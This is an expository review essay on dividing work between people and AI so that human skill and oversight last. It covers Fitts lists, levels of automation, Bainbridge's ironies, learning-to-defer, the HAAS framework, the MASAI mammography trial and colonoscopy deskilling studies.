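# Dividing work between people and AI so that human skill and control last

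## What it means to divide work between people and AI

Task allocation means deciding which parts of a job a person does, which an AI system does, and which they share. Engineers and psychologists have studied it since the early 1950s, first for aircraft and industrial plants, later for offices and hospitals. Much of the difficulty concerns what people will still be able to do after working under a given arrangement for some years.

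Software development is a good example because AI already does so much of it. Somebody has to find out what users need, choose a design, write the code, test it, review the change, decide whether to release it, and fix it when it breaks. One engineer may do all of this, but each task could go to another person or to an AI. In *HAAS*, a framework for allocating work, Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues (2026) describe an engineer who leads the design of an algorithm while an AI assistant produces candidate versions of the code. The engineer could instead write the code and let the AI review it. Or the AI could do both, and the engineer would hear about it only when something failed. Pelechano and colleagues distinguish five such modes, from human-only to fully autonomous, and choose one for each subtask.

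*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), an economic model of how firms keep workers skilled, reports that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, which engineers then approve. The share was about half in late 2025. A team that works this way may well ship more software than before, but its engineers spend their days reading code they would once have written. Two ways of dividing work can produce the same output and still give people very different practice.

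### Comparing abilities

An obvious way to divide a job is to ask who is better at each part. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report that ten psychologists wrote for an American aviation board, gave the classic answer in two lists. (The rows below do not pair up.)

| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
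| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, with great and precise force |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
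| Judgment | |

Taken literally, the lists amount to a rule: automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, point out that Fitts and his colleagues never meant the lists so strictly, and had warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build later. By 2011 computers could already beat people at some kinds of face recognition, and machine learning had given them a form of inductive reasoning. AI systems now write and debug whole programs, which takes a fair amount of improvisation. Under the literal rule, the operator's share of the work would therefore keep changing as machines improve.

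Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study human error and automation, made a deeper objection by rejecting the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths. In their view, giving a task to a computer may remove a human weakness, but it also creates new strengths and weaknesses, often ones nobody planned. For example, an engineer who writes a program may be slow but knows the code, while one who reviews a finished program has to work with unfamiliar code, a problem that no list of abilities from 1951 would have predicted. De Winter and Dodou reply that such critics never say whether to automate a given function, and that the lists still describe fairly well what engineers automate. That seems right, but a list can describe what gets automated and still be a poor guide to how automation affects people.

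Fitts came to doubt the lists as well, and in 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". The rest of the 1951 chapter has aged better. It warns that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control. It also says that people are such poor monitors that, as a rule, machines should monitor people and not the reverse.

### Levels and stages

Fitts's comparison assigns each function to either the person or the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles, where the operator and the computer shared the work. Their report gave rise to a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers a set of options, then recommends one, then carries it out if the person approves. Above that, it acts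 unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. Near the top, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at the highest level it acts without involving anyone. An editor that suggests the next line of code is low on this scale, while an agent that merges its own changes unless somebody objects within an hour is at level six.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided work into four stages, because a single ladder of automation levels doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting, and each can have its own level of automation. For example, a team that wants to find and fix security flaws could have an AI system scan the code and logs (gathering), estimate which findings are dangerous (analysis), choose a repair (decision) and install it (action).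 The team might automate the scan completely but leave the choice of repair to an engineer.

That engineer formally makes the decision, but bases it on material the AI has collected and sorted. If the scan skipped a file, the engineer's screen won't show the gap. Automating the early stages can therefore reduce what a person controls, even when that person still makes the decision. Someone told that "a human makes the final decision" learns very little without also knowing who gathered and analyzed the information.

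### Bainbridge's argument

Levels and stages describe how work is divided at one moment. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked how that division affects the operator over time. The paper deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some cockpit examples.

A designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may not form a sensible job. They are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

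Taking over a process requires practised skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the process may be a beginner again when it fails. A failure also demands more skill than normal operation, because something has already broken and the usual actions may not work.

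Diagnosis suffers in the same way. People recall knowledge well if they use it often, and they acquire diagnostic knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation could not be expected to have those skills. Losing a skill through lack of practice is now called deskilling, and failing to acquire one because the machine did the work that would have taught it is called never-skilling. Operators also need a current picture of the process. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

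Bainbridge thought watching was worse, although it looks easier. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

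Even with perfect attention, the operator could not check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant's owners installed it to decide faster than the operator and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible, since if human judgment was inadequate for the job in the first place, it is unclear what standard the operator could use.

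The better the automation works, the less often operators intervene and the less practice they get, so the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training people. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Only scattered studies support this argument, and some of it fits software badly. Unlike someone watching a dial that rarely moves, a code reviewer has something to judge in each change, often with no great hurry, and Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The point about practice still applies almost fully, because engineers learn to judge code largely by writing it and dealing with the results. The problem of checking an AI that performs better than the checker also gets harder as the AI improves.

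### Three meanings of "stable"

A division of work between people and AI can be stable in three senses. It is *fixed* if it does not change during the work, from case to case or hour to hour. It is *lasting* if it survives improvements in the AI. It is *self-sustaining* if the people's share of the work keeps them able to do that share, including handling emergencies. The division of labour in Bainbridge's plant might stay the same for twenty years without being self-sustaining, because the operators could slowly lose the ability to do their part.

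A division of work can be fixed without being lasting, and neither property determines whether people keep their skills. One company might have AI write all the code and an engineer review every change, and keep this rule through four generations of AI models. The division is fixed and lasting, but as the veterans retire, the remaining engineers have never built anything themselves and eventually approve changes with little real review. A second company might decide at the start of each project who will do what and stick to it, but give the AI a larger share whenever a better model comes out. Its division is fixed but not lasting. At a third, a scheduling program might move tasks between engineers and AI all day according to workload, while every engineer spends one day a week building software without AI. The engineers may keep their skills even though the division isn't fixed.

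In the comparison with full automation, a *stable allocation* means a division of tasks that people fix in advance and change only by deliberate decision, not case by case or whenever AI performance improves. An *adaptive allocation* shifts during the work in response to performance, workload or risk. Whether a stable allocation is also self-sustaining depends on which tasks people keep.

### Capability, reliability and the pull towards automation

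The main rival policy is *maximal automation*, which means giving the AI every task it can do at least as well or as cheaply as a person. This is close to the literal reading of Fitts's lists, with cost added. "As well" can refer to two measurements, which Singh and colleagues call capability (how good the AI's output is when the system works) and reliability (how often it works as intended). A coding agent might write better code than anyone on the team and still fail on one request in fifty, or be unavailable on the morning of an outage. Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human benchmarks, but they still call a remote specialist for guidance when the road ahead is ambiguous. The *fallback* is the person who must do the task when the AI fails, is unavailable or meets a case it cannot handle.

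A little arithmetic shows why the two need separate treatment. Singh and colleagues measure AI and worker on one scale from 0 to 1, the share of a standard workload that each completes correctly. Suppose the AI scores 0.9 when it works, it works nine times in ten, and a worker who scores 0.6 unaided steps in the rest of the time. Average output is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87.

Now let reliability rise to 99%, and let the worker's unaided score fall to 0.2 for want of practice. The average becomes

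0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.893.

Average output has risen, so a manager who tracks only the average will see only progress, but output during a failure has fallen to a third of what it was. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.) This may be a good trade-off for an online shop, but it could be a terrible one for software that runs a hospital or a power grid, where the harm from a failure can outweigh the gain on ordinary days. Higher capability alone would not help, because it does not change the number of failures.

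Singh and colleagues argue against seeing shared work as a passing phase, at least for the individual firm. Supporters of maximal automation can answer that reliability will keep rising until the human fallback hardly matters. But human skill is most valuable where the AI reaches its limits, and people meet those limits less often as the AI takes over more of the routine work.

How to divide work between people and AI is a pressing question in 2026 because people now hand over much larger tasks. AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. When AI tools suggested only a line or two at a time, engineers still wrote the rest of the program, which kept them in practice without anyone planning it. Engineers lose that practice when an agent delivers a day's work in one piece. They also have to review a large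 change without having made any of the small decisions that went into it.

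## How tasks are assigned: fixed roles, referral and adaptive systems

A hospital that buys an AI system for reading X-rays has to decide which work goes to the AI and which to its radiologists. It can assign *fixed roles*, for example by having the AI measure what is on the scan and draft the report while a radiologist makes the diagnosis. It can use *referral*, in which the AI decides the cases in which its confidence is high and passes the rest to a radiologist. Or it can use *adaptive allocation*, in which the split changes during the work, perhaps giving the AI a larger share late in a long shift. It can also combine these methods, for example by using referral for routine chest X-rays but reserving every child's scan for a radiologist.

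Most experiments have tested a simpler arrangement, in which the AI and the person both do the whole task and the person decides after seeing the AI's answer. The results have been poor, which explains much of the interest in dividing the work instead.

### When both do the whole task

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from the AI. The combinations performed better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Judged only on the outcomes these experiments measured, an employer would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the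 two.

The type of task made a difference. The combination was 0.27 below the better party when people had to choose from a set of options, and 0.19 above it when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The second figure rests on only 34 of the 370 results and is statistically compatible with zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides naturally, since a person can supply the idea and let the AI fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person had to choose between them.

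Whether people or the AI were better to begin with mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, combining the two gave a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, it gave a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments in the pool, the AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. If so, this way of working will get worse as AI improves, because people will be the better judge in fewer tasks.

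Studies of newer AI have found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, though the second figure comes from only 54 experiments. For creative work, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found that people with generative AI did 0.27 better than people without it. That comparison doesn't show whether the AI alone would have done even better.

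These averages may be too pessimistic. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the papers behind the 2024 result and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. Many real jobs provide it eventually, as when a biopsy confirms or refutes a diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models did better than either kind alone, because their different mistakes cancelled out. That study combined several independent answers, which differs from asking one doctor to accept or reject one AI suggestion.

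It is unclear whether dividing a task between people and AI works better than sharing it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the estimate was so uncertain that a sizeable loss was also possible. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different subtasks, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. Few people have studied the question directly. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on people and AI in the workplace and found only four on how to divide tasks between them.

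### Fixed roles

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) assigns fixed roles according to a task's risk and complexity. The AI does simple, low-risk tasks alone and works alongside people on complex, low-risk ones. People supervise it on simple, high-risk tasks. On complex, high-risk tasks, people lead and the AI takes an adversarial role, looking for flaws in their reasoning.

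Afroogh and colleagues also hold that no task justifies leaving AI out completely. That may be right if the only aim is the best result today, but it is much harder to accept if people are to stay able to work without AI, because they need to practise doing some tasks without it.

In radiology, the best-known proposal for fixed roles comes from Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol. In a July 2025 editorial they argued for "role separation", in which radiologists and AI take charge of different parts of the work instead of reading the same scan side by side. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises an earlier randomised study by Rajpurkar's team, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone distinguished sick from healthy patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, yet giving radiologists its results did not improve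 their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave its findings too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls automation neglect. He told Radiology Today that radiologists also make the opposite mistake, automation bias, which means accepting a machine's suggestion despite other evidence that it is wrong. With separate roles, nobody has to judge how much to trust a second opinion on the same question.

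The editorial offers three versions, which Prahlada's *Beyond Assistance* lists as AI-first, doctor-first and case allocation. In the first two, one party starts the work and the other continues from there. In case allocation, the AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and they handle the rest together, according to Radiology Business's *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

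Whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first may matter less than one would expect. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion after theirs, and 85% when the AI gave the first. The difference between the two AI groups was small enough to be chance, although the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so there was no sign on this test that the clinicians added anything to it.

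Dekker and Woods's objection to matching tasks to fixed strengths applies to all of these schemes, because handing over a task changes the work left to people. Suppose a hospital lets its AI clear the easy scans and leaves radiologists only the difficult ones. Each scan now takes longer, radiologists have no routine work to recover on, and they see fewer normal scans for comparison. The hospital assigned them the difficult scans because they were good at reading them, but they developed that skill while reading easy scans as well.

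Often the new work is checking. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to redesign 10,000 jobs in the UK Civil Service. In the redesigned jobs, administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, while assurance, which includes reviewing the AI's output, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. When the model redesigned whole teams and cut their headcount, the posts it removed came from the junior and middle grades. These are the model's proposals, not changes the Civil Service has made, but they suggest that automating one task at a time can produce a job that nobody would have chosen as a whole.

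Fixed roles are compatible with Dekker and Woods's point, but whoever sets them should examine the job left to people, and do so again after people have done it for a while.

### Referral and learning to defer

Referral needs a rule for when the AI should pass a case to a person. A typical rule, described in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), is to refer the case whenever the AI's confidence is low. This rule doesn't account for the person's accuracy. An AI that is 70% sure should pass the case to a radiologist who would be right 85% of the time, but keep it if the radiologist would be right only 60% of the time.

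*Learning to defer* makes this comparison. It grew out of work in the 1950s on classifiers that could decline to answer, and researchers turned it into a method for sharing decisions with people from 2018 onwards. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. The system has two parts. A classifier *h* looks at a case *x* and predicts the answer, and a "rejector" *r* decides who gets the case, with *r*(*x*) = 0 for the classifier and 1 for the human expert. If *y* is the true answer and *m* is the expert's, training tries to minimise the expected value of

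(1 − *r*(*x*)) · [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) · [*m* ≠ *y*],

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. This simply counts the mistakes of whoever decided. The best possible rule is then to refer a case when

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*),

that is, when the expert's chance of being right on this case is at least as high as that of the AI's best guess.

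If a scan is so unclear that the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the radiologist 55%, the rule assigns it to the AI. A system can therefore follow the rule perfectly and never show a person some of its most doubtful cases. Unless the designer changes it, the formula also counts every error equally, so a missed cancer weighs the same as a false alarm. Nor does it account for the value of practice, which radiologists get only from the cases sent to them.

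Giving a whole case to one party can also waste the information the other has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task in which the machine has access to one feature and the expert to another, and neither can reliably name the right class from one feature alone. Similarly, in a hospital, the AI may have detected a faint pattern in the image while the radiologist knows about the patient's earlier operation.

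Another weakness is that most of these systems treat the expert's accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the rate of correctly clearing healthy women fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their own system tracks the expert's recent results and refers fewer cases when these get worse. In tests with simulated experts, it beat standard learning to defer on image recognition, chest X-rays and hate speech. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) takes a similar approach, with simulated people who warm up, peak and then tire as they handle more referred cases.

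Such a system can measure the expert's accuracy only on the cases it refers. If it stops referring cases after the expert has a bad hour, it may be slow to detect that the expert has recovered. The same problem could arise over years. As the expert's skill faded, the system would send fewer cases, although someone out of practice needs more.

### The MASAI trial

Breast screening is the best real-world test of letting an AI route cases. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. They look at hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, though radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an AI could decide which scans need both readers.

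Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. This is a cautious form of referral, because the score determined how much human attention a scan got but the software never cleared a woman by itself.

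*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports the detection and workload figures.

| Outcome | With AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
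| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear screening. They were the trial's main outcome because a method that finds more cancers at screening might just be finding harmless ones. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AusDoc's headline is too strong. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. Overall, this is a very good result for a method that removed most of the second readings.

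Because the software both routed the scans and helped radiologists read them, the trial's results don't show how much each contributed. They also don't show how well the radiologists would read scans without the software after using it for several years.

Each woman's route depended on her score, but the same rule applied to everyone. Referral with a fixed cut-off can therefore be a stable way to assign tasks, provided that people change the cut-off only deliberately. If the hospital retrains or replaces the AI, a score of 10 may no longer mean the same thing, and somebody would need to check the cut-off again.

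Other trials gave the AI a bigger role. In ScreenTrustCAD, an AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The AI alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists, which was within the margin the trial allowed and is fair evidence for maximal automation. However, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, scans that the AI flagged in this trial went to a conference of radiologists, so people still had a say before anyone called a woman back.

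Evidence from the rest of radiology is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviewed 21 studies, of which 18 used old cases and only one was a randomised trial. It advises against ruling out disease solely on an AI's all-clear, but case allocation would require doing so for the easy scans.

### Adaptive allocation: the HAAS framework

*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) classifies handovers in an adaptive system by whether the person or the AI starts them and which of the two ends up in control. For example, a tired driver might switch on the autopilot, or the autopilot might return control to the driver in heavy rain.

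HAAS, the framework by Pelechano and colleagues, shows in detail how such a system could work in an office or a factory. It starts by giving every subtask five scores between 0 and 1, for repetitiveness (*r*), technical depth (*t*), creativity (*c*), ambiguity (*a*) and human interaction (*h*). A weighted sum gives the task's "AI affinity":

affinity = 0.35*r* + 0.25*t* + 0.20(1 − *c*) + 0.10(1 − *a*) + 0.10(1 − *h*)

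Take root-cause analysis, which means finding out why a program failed. It is rarely repetitive (0.10) but technically deep (0.85), and it scores 0.70 for creativity, 0.65 for ambiguity and 0.50 for human interaction. Its affinity is

0.035 + 0.2125 + 0.06 + 0.035 + 0.05 ≈ 0.39.

Boilerplate, the standard code that many programs need in nearly the same form, scores 0.90, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05 in the same order. That gives

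0.315 + 0.075 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.095 ≈ 0.76.

HAAS treats anything below 0.45 as mainly human work and anything from 0.70 up as mainly AI work, so one of the two tasks goes mainly to a person and the other mainly to AI.

More than half of the score for root-cause analysis comes from technical depth, which the formula counts in the AI's favour. Pelechano and colleagues say that organisations doing safety-critical work should treat this weight only as a starting point. The formula is essentially a Fitts list with numbers attached. It ignores how good the available AI is, so it would produce the same result for a weak model and a strong one. That makes it a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026, though it has the advantage that a new model is not automatically assigned more tasks.

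After calculating the affinity score, HAAS checks a list of rules in order of priority and applies the first one that fits before assigning the task. A rule can reserve a task for people, as with regulatory reviews, or limit the AI's autonomy. One sample rule gives the work to the AI alone if the person's fatigue passes 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pelechano and colleagues describe this as a safety exception, but it also means that the AI works unsupervised when the person is too tired to check it.

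If the rules allow more than one mode, a learning algorithm called a contextual bandit chooses between them. It tries different modes on different kinds of task, measures the results, and gradually uses the ones that did well more often. In the main tests, its reward was 30% quality, 20% speed, 10% cost and 40% the worker's well-being, with deductions for fatigue, monotony and loss of skill. Whatever it learns, it can only choose modes that the rules allow.

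HAAS uses five modes. In *Human-Only* the person works alone, and in *Copilot* the person leads and the AI assists. In *Peer* they contribute equally. In *Supervised* the AI leads and the person validates the result, and in *Autonomous* the AI works alone. These names can mislead, and rules that appear to protect human control can leave a person with much less of a task that HAAS rates as mainly human. In Copilot mode, HAAS's formulas give a rested engineer 80% of the work of root-cause analysis. The stricter sets of rules put debugging, which includes root-cause analysis, in Supervised mode, where the engineer's share is about 20%.

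Pelechano and colleagues compared five levels of rules, from none to very strong, in simulated software and manufacturing work over eight work cycles.

| Rules | Software: share done by AI alone | Software: cost per feature (€) | Manufacturing: share done by AI alone | Manufacturing: cost per batch (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 161 | 40.1% | 147 |
| Light | 55.0% | 162 | 38.7% | 145 |
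| Moderate | 22.7% | 185 | 14.7% | 151 |
| Strong | 0% | 199 | 3.1% | 139 |
| Very strong | 0% | 244 | 3.1% | 145 |

In software, each tightening of the rules raised the cost. In manufacturing, strong rules gave the lowest cost and less fatigue. Most of the work taken from the AI moved to Supervised mode, whose share of software tasks rose from 17% with no rules to 88% under strong ones. With twice as many cycles, moderate rules gave a slightly lower cost than no rules in both fields, since the algorithm had more time to learn what worked within them. Across eight scenarios, having no rules was best in four and strong rules were best in the other four.

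Giving everything to the AI was cheapest in all eight, usually by a wide margin. The inputs Pelechano and colleagues used in their simulation made this result almost inevitable, so it is a weaker argument for maximal automation than it looks. No engineers or factory workers took part. The simulated software engineer costs €50 an hour and the AI €2. An engineer who does everything alone ends up completely exhausted and produces work of quality 0.17, compared with 0.51 for the AI.

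Pelechano and colleagues also assumed the rates of fatigue and skill loss, choosing them to fit the general findings of earlier research rather than measuring them. Skill starts to fall only after the AI has done more than 80% of the work for three cycles in a row, and then by 0.003 per cycle, so it falls by less than 0.02 over an eight-cycle run. When the researchers removed skill loss from the model, the results hardly changed. HAAS can compare the costs of different rules under stated assumptions, but it cannot show which rules would keep an engineer able to find the cause of a failure without AI. That would require measuring how real people's skills change when they hand over their work.

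## What delegation does to human skill: the evidence

After a year of reading scans with an AI, a radiologist could be worse, about the same, or better at reading them alone. HAAS assumes a rate of skill loss, as do the economic models that project such losses over many years. Researchers have started to measure the effect on real people, and their results disagree more than the headlines suggest.

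### Deskilling, never-skilling and learning

Delegating work to AI can erode a skill people already have (deskilling) or keep learners from acquiring it (never-skilling). People can also learn from an AI, for example by comparing its answers with their own.

These outcomes look the same while the AI is running, so telling them apart requires measuring *unaided performance*, meaning how well a person does the task when the AI is not available. Suppose a hospital's staff all score 90 out of 100 on a set of scans with the AI's help, and the hospital then tests them without it. An experienced radiologist who scored 80 before the AI arrived now scores 65, which is deskilling. A trainee who started the year at 40 still scores 40, while trainees at a hospital without AI have reached 70. This is never-skilling, which can happen without any drop in a person's score. Another trainee, who read every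 scan before looking at the AI's answer, scores 75 and has probably learned from the AI.

Besides an unaided test, researchers need an earlier score from the same people to detect deskilling, or a comparison with similar people who learned without AI to detect never-skilling. Ideally studies would have both, because patients, workloads and staff change over time whether or not anyone uses AI, but hardly any do.

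Even a well-designed test can leave it unclear whether people who do badly without AI no longer know how to do the task, or have got used to help and don't try as hard. The reason makes no difference to a patient, but effort can presumably come back within days, while lost knowledge may take months to rebuild.

### Three studies of colonoscopy

The most direct evidence on working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

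Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Once introduced, the software switched itself on or off depending on the date. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies on the days without AI in the three months after.

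A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed its doctors for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in the doctors' performance in the rooms without AI. In those rooms, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived (a detection rate of 25% or more) kept improving, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. The analysis compares 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 done without it on similar patients, and only the second group measures unaided performance.

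*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compares how often 13 doctors in Norway found polyps before, during and after a period of using AI. Each doctor did about 100 or more colonoscopies without AI, then a similar number with it, and then more without it, for a combined total of 5,013. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change from before AI to after it in either group.

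| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, of whom 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| When the doctors worked unaided | Before AI arrived, then on AI-free days | In AI-free rooms, over three years | Before AI arrived, then after its removal |
| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
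| Unaided result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Steady or rising | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and none followed a group of doctors who never used it. Each result could therefore have causes other than AI.

Overworked doctors may look less carefully, which could explain the Polish study's result, but it isn't clear that the doctors' overall workload rose. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, but both totals leave out screening examinations, which the extra ones presumably replaced. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long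 the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

The change in patients is probably the bigger problem. After the AI was introduced, patients were slightly younger and more were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the fall. But they could adjust only for differences they had recorded, and for more than a third of the patients they didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy.

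Another figure from the same study also suggests this. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Randomised trials usually find that this kind of software raises detection by several percentage points. So either the doctors' own detection had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling had already reduced doctors' unaided detection in earlier trials, which made the benefit of AI look larger than it was. A change in the patients seems at least as likely an explanation for the lower figure.

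The fall also differed between women and men. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. Some of the overall fall may be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy did not change.

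The Japanese result also has weaknesses. Over three years, doctors could have improved for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise enthusiastic editorial, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without AI (31 invasive cancers in the group without AI, 16 in the group with it). They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths.

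Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly need software to see them. The team thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it also casts doubt on the reassuring finding about skill, which depends on the same data. If the matching left one group with nearly twice as many cancers as the other, it may not have made the groups comparable for adenomas either.

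The Norwegian study accounts for time better because it compares each doctor with themselves, but its finding of "no clear change" is uncertain. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error would still allow a fall from about 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final period. Of the thirteen doctors overall, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

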